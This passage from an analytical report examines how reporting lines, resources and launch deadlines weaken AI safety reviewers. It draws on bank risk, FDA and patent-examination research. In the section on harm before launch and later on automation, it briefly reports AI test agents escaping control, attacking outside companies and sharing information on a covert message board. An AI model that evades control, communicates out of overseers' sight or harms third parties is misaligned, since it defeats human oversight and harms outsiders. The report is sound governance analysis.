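The findings about time, staff and access apply more easily to an officer with a veto. The officer still needs early enough access to the model, people to test it and developers to explain how it works. If product managers control these things, the officer starts with the same handicap as an adviser. The officer may even face more pressure, because executives can't simply ignore a veto as they can unwelcome advice.

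There are also reasons to expect less pressure. A head of safety at a leading AI company is usually far more senior than the staff in the interviews and could probably find another job within weeks, which would lower k in the example above. Participants in both studies struggled to show that a vague or distant harm was worth a delay, but an AI safety reviewer has firmer grounds for one if a policy names dangerous capabilities in advance.

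Deng and colleagues are cautious about such comparisons because most of the studies they reviewed covered older kinds of AI, such as systems that predict whether a borrower will repay a loan. They are unsure whether the findings hold for companies that build large generative models, and call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in particular. For now, these studies are good evidence that dependence on product teams weakens advisers, but only suggestive evidence about reviewers with a veto.

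### Risk officers in banks

Banks offer a closer comparison, because their risk officers can be senior executives with power to limit what the business does. Researchers can also measure the results in money. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, published in the Journal of Finance in 2013, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 large American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

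For each company and year, Ellul and Yerramilli built an index of how strong and independent risk management was. It combined six facts:

- whether the company had a chief risk officer, responsible for risk across the whole company
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether they were among the five highest-paid executives
- how their pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board committee that oversaw risk had an independent director with experience in finance
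- whether that committee met more often than average

They used pay as a sign of power, reasoning that a company pays more to the people it listens to. The index doesn't include the risk officer's reporting line.

Companies that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to their assets and better stock returns during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as the average fall in a company's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year tended to be followed by lower tail risk in the next, even when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company only with itself at other times.

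Having a risk officer can't explain these differences, since every company in the sample had one by 2008, up from 40% in 1994. But over the whole period, the risk officer was an executive in just 40% of cases and among the five best paid in about 20%. The index's connection with risk suggests that banks don't generally appoint risk managers merely to satisfy their supervisors while leaving the real power with traders and executives, a possibility Ellul and Yerramilli took seriously.

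Ellul and Yerramilli's results don't prove that strong risk officers made banks safer, because a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and pay its risk officer well. They found some evidence of this. Banks that had done badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in the following years than other banks, perhaps because their culture had stopped them from learning. Further statistical tests suggested that changes in a bank's appetite for risk couldn't explain the whole connection, but Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledge that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

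In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied reporting lines by comparing information from American banks' filings for 2006, the last full year before the crisis, with the banks' stock returns from July 2007 to December 2008 and their profits over those two years. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than others, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse.

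Aebi and colleagues attribute this to a conflict of interest. A chief executive wants sales, assets and profits to grow, while a risk officer wants to limit the risks taken to get there. If the risk officer answers to the chief executive, growth will usually take priority. Most of their other measures of risk management, including whether the risk officer sat on the executive board and whether there was a separate risk committee, had no significant connection with a bank's results. Banks with more independent directors did no better, and on some measures did worse. An independent board therefore seems to have been little help in itself, but banks whose risk officer reported to the board had better results.

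Aebi and colleagues had basic information on 372 banks but data on reporting lines for only 85, most of them large. When they checked another 25 banks at random, none had published enough detail. They also could not rule out that some unmeasured quality, such as cautious directors, led a bank both to have its risk officer report to the board and to avoid bad loans. But because they compared reporting lines in 2006 with later results, the crisis cannot have caused the reporting lines.

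Both studies mainly measured outcomes for the banks and their shareholders, and a reviewer who protects shareholders well won't necessarily protect outsiders. Reporting to the board helps outsiders only if the directors care about them or have a legal duty to consider their interests.

A strong risk officer is also a burden in good years. Aebi and colleagues point out that banks were earning returns on equity of around 30% before the crisis, so a strict officer would have made a bank look worse than its rivals. Ellul and Yerramilli found that stronger risk management was associated with higher stock returns during the crisis but not in normal years. Investors therefore seem to give executives little reason to strengthen a risk officer's authority until it is too late. AI companies that are growing fast and haven't had a catastrophe are in much the same situation as those banks were in 2006.

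### A dotted line at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo shows what a secondary reporting line can be worth. Employees of its retail arm, the Community Bank, opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for to meet sales targets. Wells Fargo's independent directors investigated and published their *Sales Practices Investigation Report* in April 2017.

They found that Wells Fargo had spread its risk staff among its businesses. The Community Bank's senior risk officer reported directly to the head of the Community Bank and had only a dotted line to the company's chief risk officer. Risk staff answered mainly to the managers who had set the sales targets, and the company was proud of letting its businesses run themselves. The central risk department had to persuade a business that could largely ignore it to share information and make changes. After the scandal, Wells Fargo made risk staff in the businesses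 report to the central department.

The directors mainly blamed the sales targets and the pressure to meet them, so the reporting lines are better seen as a reason the problem lasted than as its cause. Many people knew about the misconduct through complaints and dismissals, and senior executives were slow to accept how widespread it was. A direct line to the chief risk officer would have helped only if that officer had been willing to challenge one of the bank's most successful businesses.

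A dotted reporting line can fail even when everyone means well. Suppose a worrying finding has to pass through three managers to reach the board, and each manager settles one in five of the findings they receive without passing them up. Only about 51% of findings then reach the board. A reviewer with the right to go straight to the board could avoid this loss, but would have to decide each time whether to embarrass the three managers, one of whom sets the reviewer's pay.

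### An unexpected cost of reporting to the board

An experiment on internal auditors complicates the apparent case for having reviewers report to the board. In *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (2010), Norman, Rose and Rose asked experienced internal auditors, who check their own company's accounts and controls, to assess the risk of fraud in a hypothetical company. Some were to report to management and others to the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the accounts.

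The auditors who reported to the audit committee felt more personally threatened when they had to report a high risk, and gave lower estimates of that risk, than those who reported to management. This contradicts the standard advice, which holds that reporting to the committee should make auditors franker.

A plausible reason is that telling the committee has larger consequences. An auditor can raise a suspicion with a manager informally and withdraw it if it is wrong. Raising it with the committee may start an investigation, offend managers the auditor must work with for years, and make the auditor look foolish if there was no fraud. Reporting to the board can therefore increase the personal risk of raising an alarm instead of reducing it.

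The experiment doesn't directly contradict the results from banks. The auditors responded to a written case, while Aebi and colleagues measured the performance of real banks, whose risk officers were probably more senior than most auditors and more used to dealing with directors. Estimating fraud risk is also different from deciding to limit lending. Reporting to the board may make reviewers more cautious about what they say but also make the board more likely to act on it, so the overall effect could go either way.

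The experiment suggests that it is risky to give reviewers access to the board while management still controls their pay and careers. Every serious finding then goes over the boss's head, and the boss can still retaliate. Giving the board control of the reviewer's pay and dismissal as well would remove that threat, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who is afraid of the directors. Regular private meetings between the reviewer and the directors might help, because it is easier to mention a doubt at a meeting that was already scheduled.

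### Who the AI companies' safety heads answer to

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, explained the July 2026 reorganisation to safety staff in a memo. The memo and Amelia Glaese's title, vice president of research and safety, are consistent with safety work now coming under Chen. But the memo is better evidence of who led the reorganisation than of who sets the pay of Saachi Jain, the interim head of safety systems, or who could dismiss her.

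If Jain does answer to Chen, her boss is responsible for the models she has to judge. In banks, this kind of arrangement went with worse results, and Jain's may go a step further, since a research chief is closer to the models than a chief executive is. But a research chief may care less than a head of products about a particular launch date, and more about whether a model works properly. And OpenAI still dropped GPT-6.1 Astra after the reorganisation.

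In the better-performing banks that Aebi and colleagues studied, a risk officer reported to the board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee resembles those boards, except that company leadership was to brief it. The important questions are whether the head of safety can speak to the committee without other executives in the room, and whether the committee has any say over that person's pay or dismissal.

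Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer must both agree on a model, but the policy does not specify who appoints and removes the officer. If the chief executive does, one of the two people who must agree can replace the other. The board must approve changes to the policy, which protects the officer's role but does not by itself protect the person who holds it.

Lila Ibrahim, who co-chairs Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, is senior enough to be heard, and Ellul and Yerramilli's evidence suggests that such seniority helps. But she is also chief operating officer, and a delayed model could make it harder for her to meet her responsibilities in that role. The Launch Review forum approves releases, and its independence depends on who sits on it and who sets their pay.

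## Launch schedules: review that comes too late to change the outcome

A reviewer who answers to the board and has enough staff and chips can still get a model too late. A launch date limits how much the reviewer can learn before deciding. Refusing close to that date also costs the company more, because by then it has usually promised the model to customers and counted on the revenue. An extra week of testing gives the reviewer more evidence, but refusing becomes even more expensive if executives keep making promises during that week.

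### What a promised date does to a decision

In the earlier example, the reviewer weighed a loss of 100 from releasing a defective model against a cost of 20 from stopping a sound one. More generally, let L be the loss from releasing a defective model, C the cost of stopping a sound one, and p the chance of a defect. Stopping is better when

pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + L).

With L at 100 and C at 20, the reviewer should stop the launch if the chance of a defect is above 17%. If the company then signs contracts and announces a date, C might rise to 100, and that threshold would rise to 50% even though the model is no safer and nobody has cut the tests.

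Only costs that the company can still avoid belong in C. Money already spent on a launch event is gone either way, so it is no reason to launch. Compensation for late delivery counts, as does the loss of customers who would leave for a rival. People who include the spent money in C will demand even stronger evidence.

The formula may understate the effect of contracts, because a customer can claim compensation for a late model whether or not it had a defect. If commitments add K to the cost of stopping any model, the same arithmetic as for a reviewer who loses part of a bonus shows that the chance of a defect must exceed (20 + K)/120 before the reviewer will stop it. When K is 80, this threshold is 83%, while the formula gives 50%.

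Commitments usually grow during testing. Suppose a model is defective, and its reviewer initially puts the chance of a defect at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Every two weeks, the test results double those odds, and new contracts double the cost of stopping.

| Week | Cost of stopping a sound model | Chance of a defect needed to stop | Chance of a defect on the evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 20% | 18% |
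| 4 | 50 | 33% | 31% |
| 6 | 100 | 50% | 47% |
| 8 | 200 | 67% | 64% |

The reviewer never has quite enough evidence to stop the launch, even though by week 8 the model is more likely to be defective than not. If the cost had stayed at 25, the reviewer would have stopped the launch in week 4. Real costs don't rise this neatly, but something similar will happen wherever a company makes commitments about as fast as its reviewers gather evidence. A reviewer who expected this could ask executives in week 2 to postpone new contracts, which would cost little at that point, but contracts are a commercial matter and most reviewers probably have no say in them.

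Whether the reviewer should count these costs at all is debatable. A hospital that has planned around a delivery date does lose something if the model is late. But if reviewers give full weight to every commitment, executives can raise the threshold for stopping a launch by making more commitments. A fixed limit on risk, such as the 2% in the earlier example, avoids this because it doesn't depend on C. Executives would then have a reason to push for a lower estimate of the risk.

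The company's own threshold is even higher if other people bear much of the harm from a defective model. If the company expects to bear only 10 of the 100 in harm, it gains from stopping only when the chance of a defect is above 67% with C at 20, and above 91% with C at 100.

Selling shares to the public could be an especially large commitment. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both filed paperwork for this in mid-2026, and tentatively planned to go public as early as the end of the year. A late flagship model or a serious accident could lower the price investors are willing to pay. The article also mentions sceptics who think both companies have financial reasons to wait. It isn't clear whether the plans encourage earlier or later launches, and the article doesn't connect them with any particular safety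 review.

### Harm before the launch

If a company schedules its safety review by counting back from the public launch, its own staff may have been using the model for months before the review. Suppose a model in internal use has a 1% chance each week of causing a serious accident. Over 12 weeks, the chance of at least one accident is about 11%. A review at the end of those 12 weeks can't prevent any of those accidents, however thorough it is.

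The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during a test. According to Hindustan Times, investigators inside and outside OpenAI agree that the company lost control of several iterations of more than 1,200 agents for weeks. Anthropic's test agents attacked outside companies after Anthropic and its testing partner, the startup Irregular, accidentally gave them internet access. A right to stop a release could not have prevented either incident, because the testing itself caused the harm.

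If a test can itself cause an accident, running it for more days makes an accident more likely, unless someone has first checked that the model can't get out of the test environment. This check has to happen before the model gets tools or a network connection, which may be long before anyone has set a launch date.

Internal use also makes a model harder to stop. Engineers come to rely on it to write code, and other teams build their tools around it, so withdrawing it would slow the whole company. In the formula, C rises before the company has signed any customers. Internal use does let reviewers see how the model behaves in real work, but they need access to the records and time to read them. Hindustan Times reports that the AI companies had missed a series of unexpected incidents during their own tests.

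### Drug reviews and the clock

Drug regulators offer better evidence on deadlines than AI companies do, because researchers can find out when a regulator approved a drug and what went wrong with it afterwards.

For two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. In 1992, Congress let it charge drug companies fees, which paid for more staff, in return for meeting deadlines. The FDA had six months to review "priority" drugs, which promised a significant improvement over existing treatments, and 12 months (later 10) for others. It had to review nine out of ten drugs on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

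In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. FDA officials, including Clark Nardinelli, challenged the finding in the same journal.

Carpenter returned to the subject with Chattopadhyay and other colleagues in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), using data for more years. They first examined when the FDA made its decisions on 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the rate at which the FDA approved drugs that were still waiting. Under the six-month deadline for priority drugs, this rate was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month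 it had fallen nearly twelvefold. No such peak appeared before the deadlines existed. For other drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month under the 12-month deadline and in the tenth month under the 10-month one. The change of deadline seems the only plausible explanation for this shift.

They then compared the safety of drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with that of drugs it approved at other times. The sample was 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, except in the analysis of safety alerts, which used 247. The ranges in the table are calculated from their published standard errors.

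| Later problem | Approved just before a deadline, compared with other times | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning (a prominent safety warning on the label) | Odds 3.3 times as high | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | Odds 6.9 times as high | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Discontinued dosage form | Odds 1.5 times as high | 0.8 to 2.9 |

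At those odds, if 4% of other drugs later needed a new black-box warning, about 12% of the deadline drugs would. The estimates have very wide ranges because few drugs have serious problems, so the study is better evidence that a problem exists than of its size.

The drugs approved just before their deadlines may have been harder cases. The FDA can approve an obviously good drug early, while a doubtful one takes until the last month and would probably have more problems even without a deadline. Carpenter and colleagues accounted for the disease, the year, the drug's priority status and the number of earlier drugs for the same disease. They also compared the deadline drugs with drugs the FDA had approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed, and got a similar result. This answers the objection well, although the researchers acknowledge that the drugs could still differ in other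 ways.

The researchers suspect that the damage happens at the end of a review, when the FDA consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff worried about a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely than earlier drugs to go before an advisory committee. Approval close to a deadline may have made this even less likely, but that effect was statistically significant in only one of two analyses. If the researchers are right, a deadline can cut short the discussion of what the main tests mean, even when the tests themselves are unaffected. An AI company would have that discussion when deciding who may use a model and which safeguards the model needs.

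Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, offer a different explanation for serious problems after approval. Two of them, Nardinelli and Michael Lanthier, were among those who had challenged the 2008 finding. The team found that priority drugs and drugs already approved with a boxed warning had more serious problems later, but that other easily quantified information from the review generally didn't predict them. They conclude that such problems might not be avoidable with current review data. If so, extra weeks of review would be of little use, though they could still help if a careful reader noticed something in an application that is hard to quantify, or if they led to a better label that made a risky drug safer to use.

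The FDA's experience also complicates the case for making developers prove safety. A company can't sell a drug until the FDA approves it, so an unfinished review keeps the drug off the market. In the earlier example, that was enough to give executives a reason to fund review. But the FDA faced an immediate and visible penalty for being late, while a bad approval would damage its reputation years later, if at all. Requiring a launch to wait for review therefore protects less when the reviewer is punished for the delay.

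### Rushing without an official deadline

Regulators also hurry to meet dates that nobody enforces. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) examined drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, mostly from 1980 to the mid-2010s. Almost 19% of them came in December, compared with about 8% a month if they were spread evenly. In the United States, approvals were also about 45% higher in the last ten days of a month than in an earlier ten-day period.

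Cohen and colleagues know of no country that formally judges its drug regulators on their output for the calendar year. The FDA reports its approvals by fiscal year, so an official target should have produced a surge in September, when that year ends. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before the Lunar New Year only in the three Asian countries. The researchers think that regulators want to finish pending work before a break.

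Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The December result is statistically strong in the European data but only marginal in the American data. The result for drugs approved at the end of a month is strong in the American data and marginal in the European data. December drugs also had more reports of adverse effects in years when regulators had left an unusually large share of their approvals until December, as one would expect if haste was the cause.

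The researchers checked several other explanations. Drugs approved in December were not chemically more novel, so regulators don't seem to have saved the difficult cases for the end of the year. American drugs due for a decision in December had no more problems than others, which suggests that companies weren't timing risky applications to reach a busy office. The American results also held when the researchers allowed for the size of each drug's market, since drugs taken by more people attract more reports.

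Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. The estimate is fragile because it attributes all the extra reported deaths to haste, and a report of a death doesn't prove that the drug caused it. It also leaves out patients whom a faster approval helped. The researchers say they can't tell whether the rush did more harm than good overall, since regulators may be too cautious the rest of the year. But a regulator that wanted to be less cautious would have no reason to speed up approvals only in December.

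An AI company could therefore rush a review before a conference or the end of a quarter even if it had signed no contracts and announced no date. Drug approvals surged, although regulators could also have finished their pending reviews by rejecting drugs. The researchers suggest this is because outsiders count approvals as output and nobody can observe the harm that a rejection prevented. A reviewer at an AI company is in a similar position, with the added pressure of colleagues waiting for the launch.

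### Patent examiners with less time

Limiting a reviewer's time helps an applicant most when approval is the default, as it is for US patents. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, and an examiner who can't state a good reason to refuse must grant it. Examiners spend an average of only 19 hours on an application, including reading it, searching for earlier inventions and answering the applicant's arguments.

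Frakes and Wasserman (2017) examined whether the time allotted for reviewing patent applications leads examiners to grant them. They used the fact that each step up in pay grade cuts an examiner's time per application by roughly 10% to 15%. They followed individual examiners through more than a million applications that the Patent Office decided between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors assign applications within a technical field more or less at random, so a promoted examiner doesn't start receiving better inventions.

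Frakes and Wasserman found that when examiners rose through enough grades to cut the time they had for each application roughly in half, the share of applications granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points, a relative increase of 15% to 28%. Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions. They were also less likely to refuse an application because the invention was obvious, an objection that is especially slow to prepare because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents.

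A promotion could change an examiner's behaviour in other ways, so the researchers used promotions and pay rises that left the hours unchanged as a comparison. They also separated the effect of promotion from that of years of experience. To check whether the extra patents were worse, they looked at the same inventors' applications in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices have similar standards and spend more on each application. Those offices were less likely to grant patents on the inventions that hurried American examiners had approved. This evidence is indirect, but it makes it less likely that the American examiners had merely stopped making unreasonable objections.

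Halving an examiner's time can let more flawed applications through, even if the examiner is just as careful and has the same right to refuse them. Suppose an application has a fatal flaw that takes ten hours to find on average, and the examiner is equally likely to find it in any hour of searching. The examiner would miss it about 14% of the time in a 20-hour review (e^(−20/10) ≈ 0.14) and about 37% of the time in a ten-hour review.

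Patent examiners can also grant a patent more quickly than they can refuse one. A grant needs essentially no justification, but a refusal takes time to write, and answering the applicant's reply takes more. Safety reviewers at AI companies probably face the same imbalance, because they have to persuade executives when they object to a launch but usually not when they approve one.

Of the studies on deadlines, the patent examiner study comes closest to isolating the effect of time, because it compares the same people doing the same job with more and fewer hours. Its main limitation for AI is that patent examiners handle a steady flow of fairly standard cases, while a safety reviewer may see only a few models a year, and each decision may get much more attention.

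### Testing time at AI companies

The evidence from AI companies is much thinner. The 2025 reports of shorter safety reviews at OpenAI and the company's reply that automation had helped could both be right. Comparing how long reviews took doesn't show how many runs the testers completed, how many people read the results, or whether anyone could have delayed the launch if the results had been bad.

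The value of testing also depends on which version of the model the testers had. Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before its release, so testers may learn less about the final product from a month with an early version than from a week with the finished one. But testing only the finished model leaves hardly any time to fix what they find. The best arrangement is probably early access followed by a shorter check at the end. A published figure for "testing time" is hard to interpret unless the company says which of these stages it covers.

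Anthropic's evaluations that finished three days late are a small example of a company missing a deadline rather than compromising a test. However, the deadline was for periodic testing, and missing it was presumably much less damaging to the company than postponing a launch would have been.

For people outside a company, when a review starts can matter more than how long it lasts. Anthropic's external reviewers, for example, normally start their 30-day review only after the company has made its decision. In September 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei pledged to give third-party evaluators early access to their companies' systems, Hindustan Times reported. This should let evaluators raise objections while changes are still easy to make, though it doesn't give them a right to delay anything. Ethics staff would benefit in the same way if product teams consulted them before training a model.

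OpenAI's decision to drop the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a launch plan doesn't always determine whether a model is released. How much the decision reveals about schedule pressure depends on what OpenAI had already promised customers, because a plan that few people know about is much easier to abandon than a signed contract.

### What can be said for a deadline

Without deadlines, a reviewer can needlessly delay a good product. The average FDA review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to figures cited by KFF Health News, which benefited patients who needed the drugs. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm. An AI company can make a similar argument about a model that helps with medical research or finds security flaws before criminals do.

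But Congress had combined the deadlines with new funding. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and the new fees helped pay for the added staff. Some of the improvement must have come from having more reviewers, so the FDA's record does little to justify shortening a review without adding reviewers. As in the earlier example of queues, a request to a busy team may spend most of its time waiting. An executive who wants faster reviews can hire more people to shorten the wait instead of shortening the tests.

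Automation is a better reason to shorten a review, but only up to a point. Suppose a review takes 20 working days, with 12 spent running tests and eight spent interpreting the results and deciding what to do. If machines run the tests ten times as fast, the review takes a little over nine days. Cutting it to nine days therefore loses almost no time for judgement, while cutting it to four removes more than half of that time. Running the same tests in parallel to get this speedup would also require about ten times as many chips at once, and executives decide whether to provide them. Some dangers may also take time to appear. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face shared information on a covert message board, and a test that ends after an hour could miss that kind of cooperation.

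A company can also release a model in stages, starting with a small group of users, and correct problems before more people get access. A mistake in the first stage then does less damage, so it is reasonable to go ahead with less evidence. The first stage also produces evidence. If 1,000 users each run a model three times a day for ten days without a failure, the company has 30,000 clean runs, enough to rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 10,000. A review team might need months to do that many runs itself.

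Staged release works best for failures that are frequent, easy to notice and possible to undo. Users may not recognise a subtle defect, and somebody at the company has to read their complaints. It works badly when a single failure could be catastrophic, because the first stage may already include the user who causes it. Regulators can restrict or withdraw a drug after approval, but harm often takes years to become clear, and many patients will have taken the drug by then.

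Withdrawing a model also costs more with every stage, because customers build products on it and the company comes to depend on the revenue. C therefore keeps rising after the launch, as it did before. If C reaches 400 while the possible loss stays at 100, the company will withdraw the model only when it is more than 80% sure of a defect. A company that plans to correct its mistakes later should decide what evidence would make it stop before the first stage, while stopping still costs little.

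## When a budget or schedule decision counts as an override

Every company has to ration chips, staff and time. An executive who gives a safety officer four days of testing instead of three weeks may be undermining the officer's veto or sensibly saving time, and the two can look identical when the decision is made. The definition of an override can't include every refused request, because it would then cover most ordinary management decisions, but it also can't require an admitted plot, because almost no case would qualify.

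People could use at least three tests to decide whether a budget or schedule decision counts as an override: what the executive wanted, what the decision did to the review's outcome, or whether the executive knowingly left the review short of what the company's own policy requires.

### Intent

Under an intent standard, a cut is an override if the executive made it to get a launch past review. This fits how most people assign blame, because it separates an executive who meant to evade review from one who ran out of chips. But intent is very hard to prove. An executive with a launch date and a shortage can honestly cite the shortage, and may not know which of the two mattered more. Circumstances sometimes provide evidence of intent, such as when an executive cuts only the tests most likely to find problems, or refuses a test that would use a tiny fraction of a day's computing capacity.

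A bigger problem is that the danger of a decision depends little on the intent behind it. An under-resourced test misses the same defects whatever the executive wanted, and an executive who cuts a redundant test out of spite does no harm.

### Effect

Under an effect standard, a cut is an override if a fuller review would have led to a different decision. This follows from what an informal override is, so it would be the right standard if we had perfect information. But applying it requires knowing what a review that never took place would have found.

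In the earlier example, where 10% of models were defective, the reviewer stopped 13.5% of launches with the good test and none with the starved test. So for any single launch after the cut, there is only a 13.5% chance that the cut changed the decision. If the model later turns out to be defective, there is a 90% chance that the good test would have caught it, but by then the harm may have happened.

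A long record of launches is more informative. With the good test, 20 launches in a row without a refusal would happen only about 5% of the time (0.865²⁰ ≈ 0.055), so such a run would be suspicious. But an AI company may not launch 20 comparable models before both the models and the tests change. The calculation also assumes that one model in ten is defective, which is probably what people would be arguing about.

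Judging by results also makes blame a matter of luck, since two executives could make the same cut and only one of their models might be defective. It is fairer to judge a cut by how much it reduced the chance of stopping a defective model, which someone who knows the tests can estimate in advance. In the example, the severe cut reduced that chance from 90% to zero, and the moderate cut reduced it from 90% to 60%. The severe cut is surely an override by this standard. The moderate cut is an override only if a drop of that size is unacceptable, and people have to decide the acceptable size on other grounds.

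### Knowing shortfall

The company's own policy can set the testing requirement against which a shortfall is measured. Suppose the policy requires tests that can rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000. A reviewer writes to an executive that the approved chips are enough for only 300 runs, which can rule out only a failure rate above 1 in 100. The executive replies that the launch date stands, and the launch goes ahead. Under a shortfall standard, this is an override, and the two messages are enough to prove it without evidence of the executive's motives or of what the missing 2,700 runs would have found.

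Giving a required review too little compute, staff or time overlaps with skipping it, but is harder to spot because the records show a signed approval that looks like any other instead of an obvious gap.

The shortfall standard depends on how specific and demanding the policy is. Anthropic's officer oversees the allocation of "sufficient resources", and two honest people could disagree about whether four days is sufficient. A company that promises little can give reviewers too few resources without falling short of its policy. Executives can also avoid learning about a shortfall, for example by signaling to reviewers that complaints about chips are unwelcome. It would be reasonable to treat an executive who discouraged warnings as having received them.

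Even so, this is the most practical of the three standards for someone inside the company, because they can use it to identify an override before the launch. The effect standard still best describes why an override matters, and intent mainly helps in deciding how severely to treat the person responsible.

### A president and an agency

*Structural Deregulation* (Freeman and Jacobs, 2021) describes a similar problem in American government. A president can undermine an agency's ability to do the job Congress gave it while the law that created the job stays in force. The president can leave the agency short of staff or without a permanent head, move its resources elsewhere, sideline its experts, damage its reputation or keep it occupied with busywork. Most of these tactics have a counterpart in safety review. For example, a safety team that has to answer hundreds of trivial requests has less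 time to review a dangerous model, even if its budget and headcount stay the same.

Freeman and Jacobs contrast structural deregulation with "substantive" deregulation, in which an administration weakens or repeals particular rules. Substantive deregulation usually involves a public procedure and a chance for courts to intervene, and the next administration can reverse it fairly easily. Structural deregulation happens largely out of sight, and the next administration has to spend time rebuilding what the agency lost. Anthropic's public rewriting of its pause commitment in February 2026 resembles the substantive kind, while cutting a test from three weeks to four days resembles the structural kind.

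Freeman and Jacobs also distinguish structural deregulation from ordinary management. They exclude standard policy differences and changes in enforcement priorities, which they expect to vary somewhat between administrations. They reserve the term for steps that incapacitate an institution, although they accept that an extreme campaign against particular rules might eventually amount to the same thing. Many of the decisions they have in mind look minor individually, and the damage becomes clear only when someone adds them up.

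Their account depends partly on intent. They write about presidents who set out to weaken agencies, and name Richard Nixon and Ronald Reagan as earlier examples, whose methods ranged from withholding money to deliberate understaffing. The office move that made the Dallas thrift supervisors lose most of their staff would fit this account poorly, because nobody seems to have wanted that result. So would an AI executive who leaves review short of resources through neglect.

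Freeman and Jacobs find that the law offers little protection. For example, the main federal statute on how agencies make rules exempts matters of agency management and personnel. Laws that protect civil servants and agency budgets can be worked around. AI companies' policies similarly fail to address the people and chips that a review needs.

The comparison fails in several places. Congress gives an agency its mandate, and the president has a constitutional duty to carry out the laws faithfully. At an AI company, the executives who control the reviewers' budget usually also write the policy or propose changes to it, so they are not defying a separate lawmaker. The board is the closest equivalent to Congress, but its members have a stake in the company's success.

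Structural deregulation also differs in scale, because it builds up over many decisions, while a single refusal of chips in the week before a launch can be enough to make a veto ineffective. Cutting an agency's resources helps the businesses it oversees only if they can act without its permission, and a drug company waiting for FDA approval can't.

### Five hard cases

The three standards often disagree about ordinary decisions.

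| Decision | Intent to get past review | Effect on launches | Knowing shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cut for all teams | Unlikely | Likely, unless the number of launches falls too | Once reviewers warn that they can't finish the required tests |
| Safety budget grows more slowly than the number of launches | Hard to show | Builds up over years | From the first launch that goes ahead without the required tests |
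| Automated tests replace staff | Depends on why the company chose them | Depends on what the automated tests miss | Only if the policy requires something they can't do |
| Executive refuses an inflated request | Possible | None, if the reviewers still get what they need | No |
| Company sets a launch date before anyone knows of a danger | Unlikely | None, unless the review needs more time | Once executives keep the date despite a warning |

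Cutting every team by the same percentage can affect some teams much more than others. In the queue example, a safety team that lost a tenth of its capacity took twice as long on average to finish a review, because developers still sent eight requests a month. If the developers' own cut reduces their requests to 7.2 a month, the average is 1/(9 − 7.2), or 0.56 months, close to the original half a month. So the cut is fairly harmless if the company also launches less. If it keeps every launch date, much of the burden falls on review, and executives can't defend themselves by pointing out that everyone lost the same percentage.

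An override is harder to recognise when the safety budget grows too slowly, because every year's budget is larger than the last. Suppose the safety budget grows by 20% a year and the number of launches by 50%. The money for each launch then falls by a fifth every year, and by almost half in three years (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). A test of 3,000 runs would shrink to about 1,500 even if the cost of a run stayed the same. There may be no single budget that counts as an override, but eventually the reviewers won't be able to afford the tests that the policy requires for a launch. The override occurs if executives know this and launch anyway. If the policy only promises a rising total for safety, checking compliance with it would never reveal the problem.

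The shortfall standard can miss the harm done by replacing staff with automated tests. Suppose researchers plant defects in test models, and one defect in five is of a new kind. Staff catch 80% of both familiar and new defects. Automated tests catch 95% of familiar defects but only 20% of new ones, which is also 80% overall. Replacing the staff would make the company four times as likely to miss a new kind of defect. Yet its policy may not require tests for dangers that nobody has named, in which case there is no shortfall. The effect standard works better here because review has become worse at finding the dangers people understand least.

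An executive who dismisses the staff before anyone has compared the two methods doesn't know whether the new review is adequate. A strict reading of the shortfall standard would excuse the dismissal because the executive didn't know the review was inadequate, but it probably shouldn't.

The easiest case is when an executive refuses an inflated request. If the policy calls for 3,000 runs, the reviewers ask for 30,000 and the executive grants 3,000, the review still meets the policy, even if the executive refused the rest out of impatience to launch. In practice, the executive may not know that the request was inflated.

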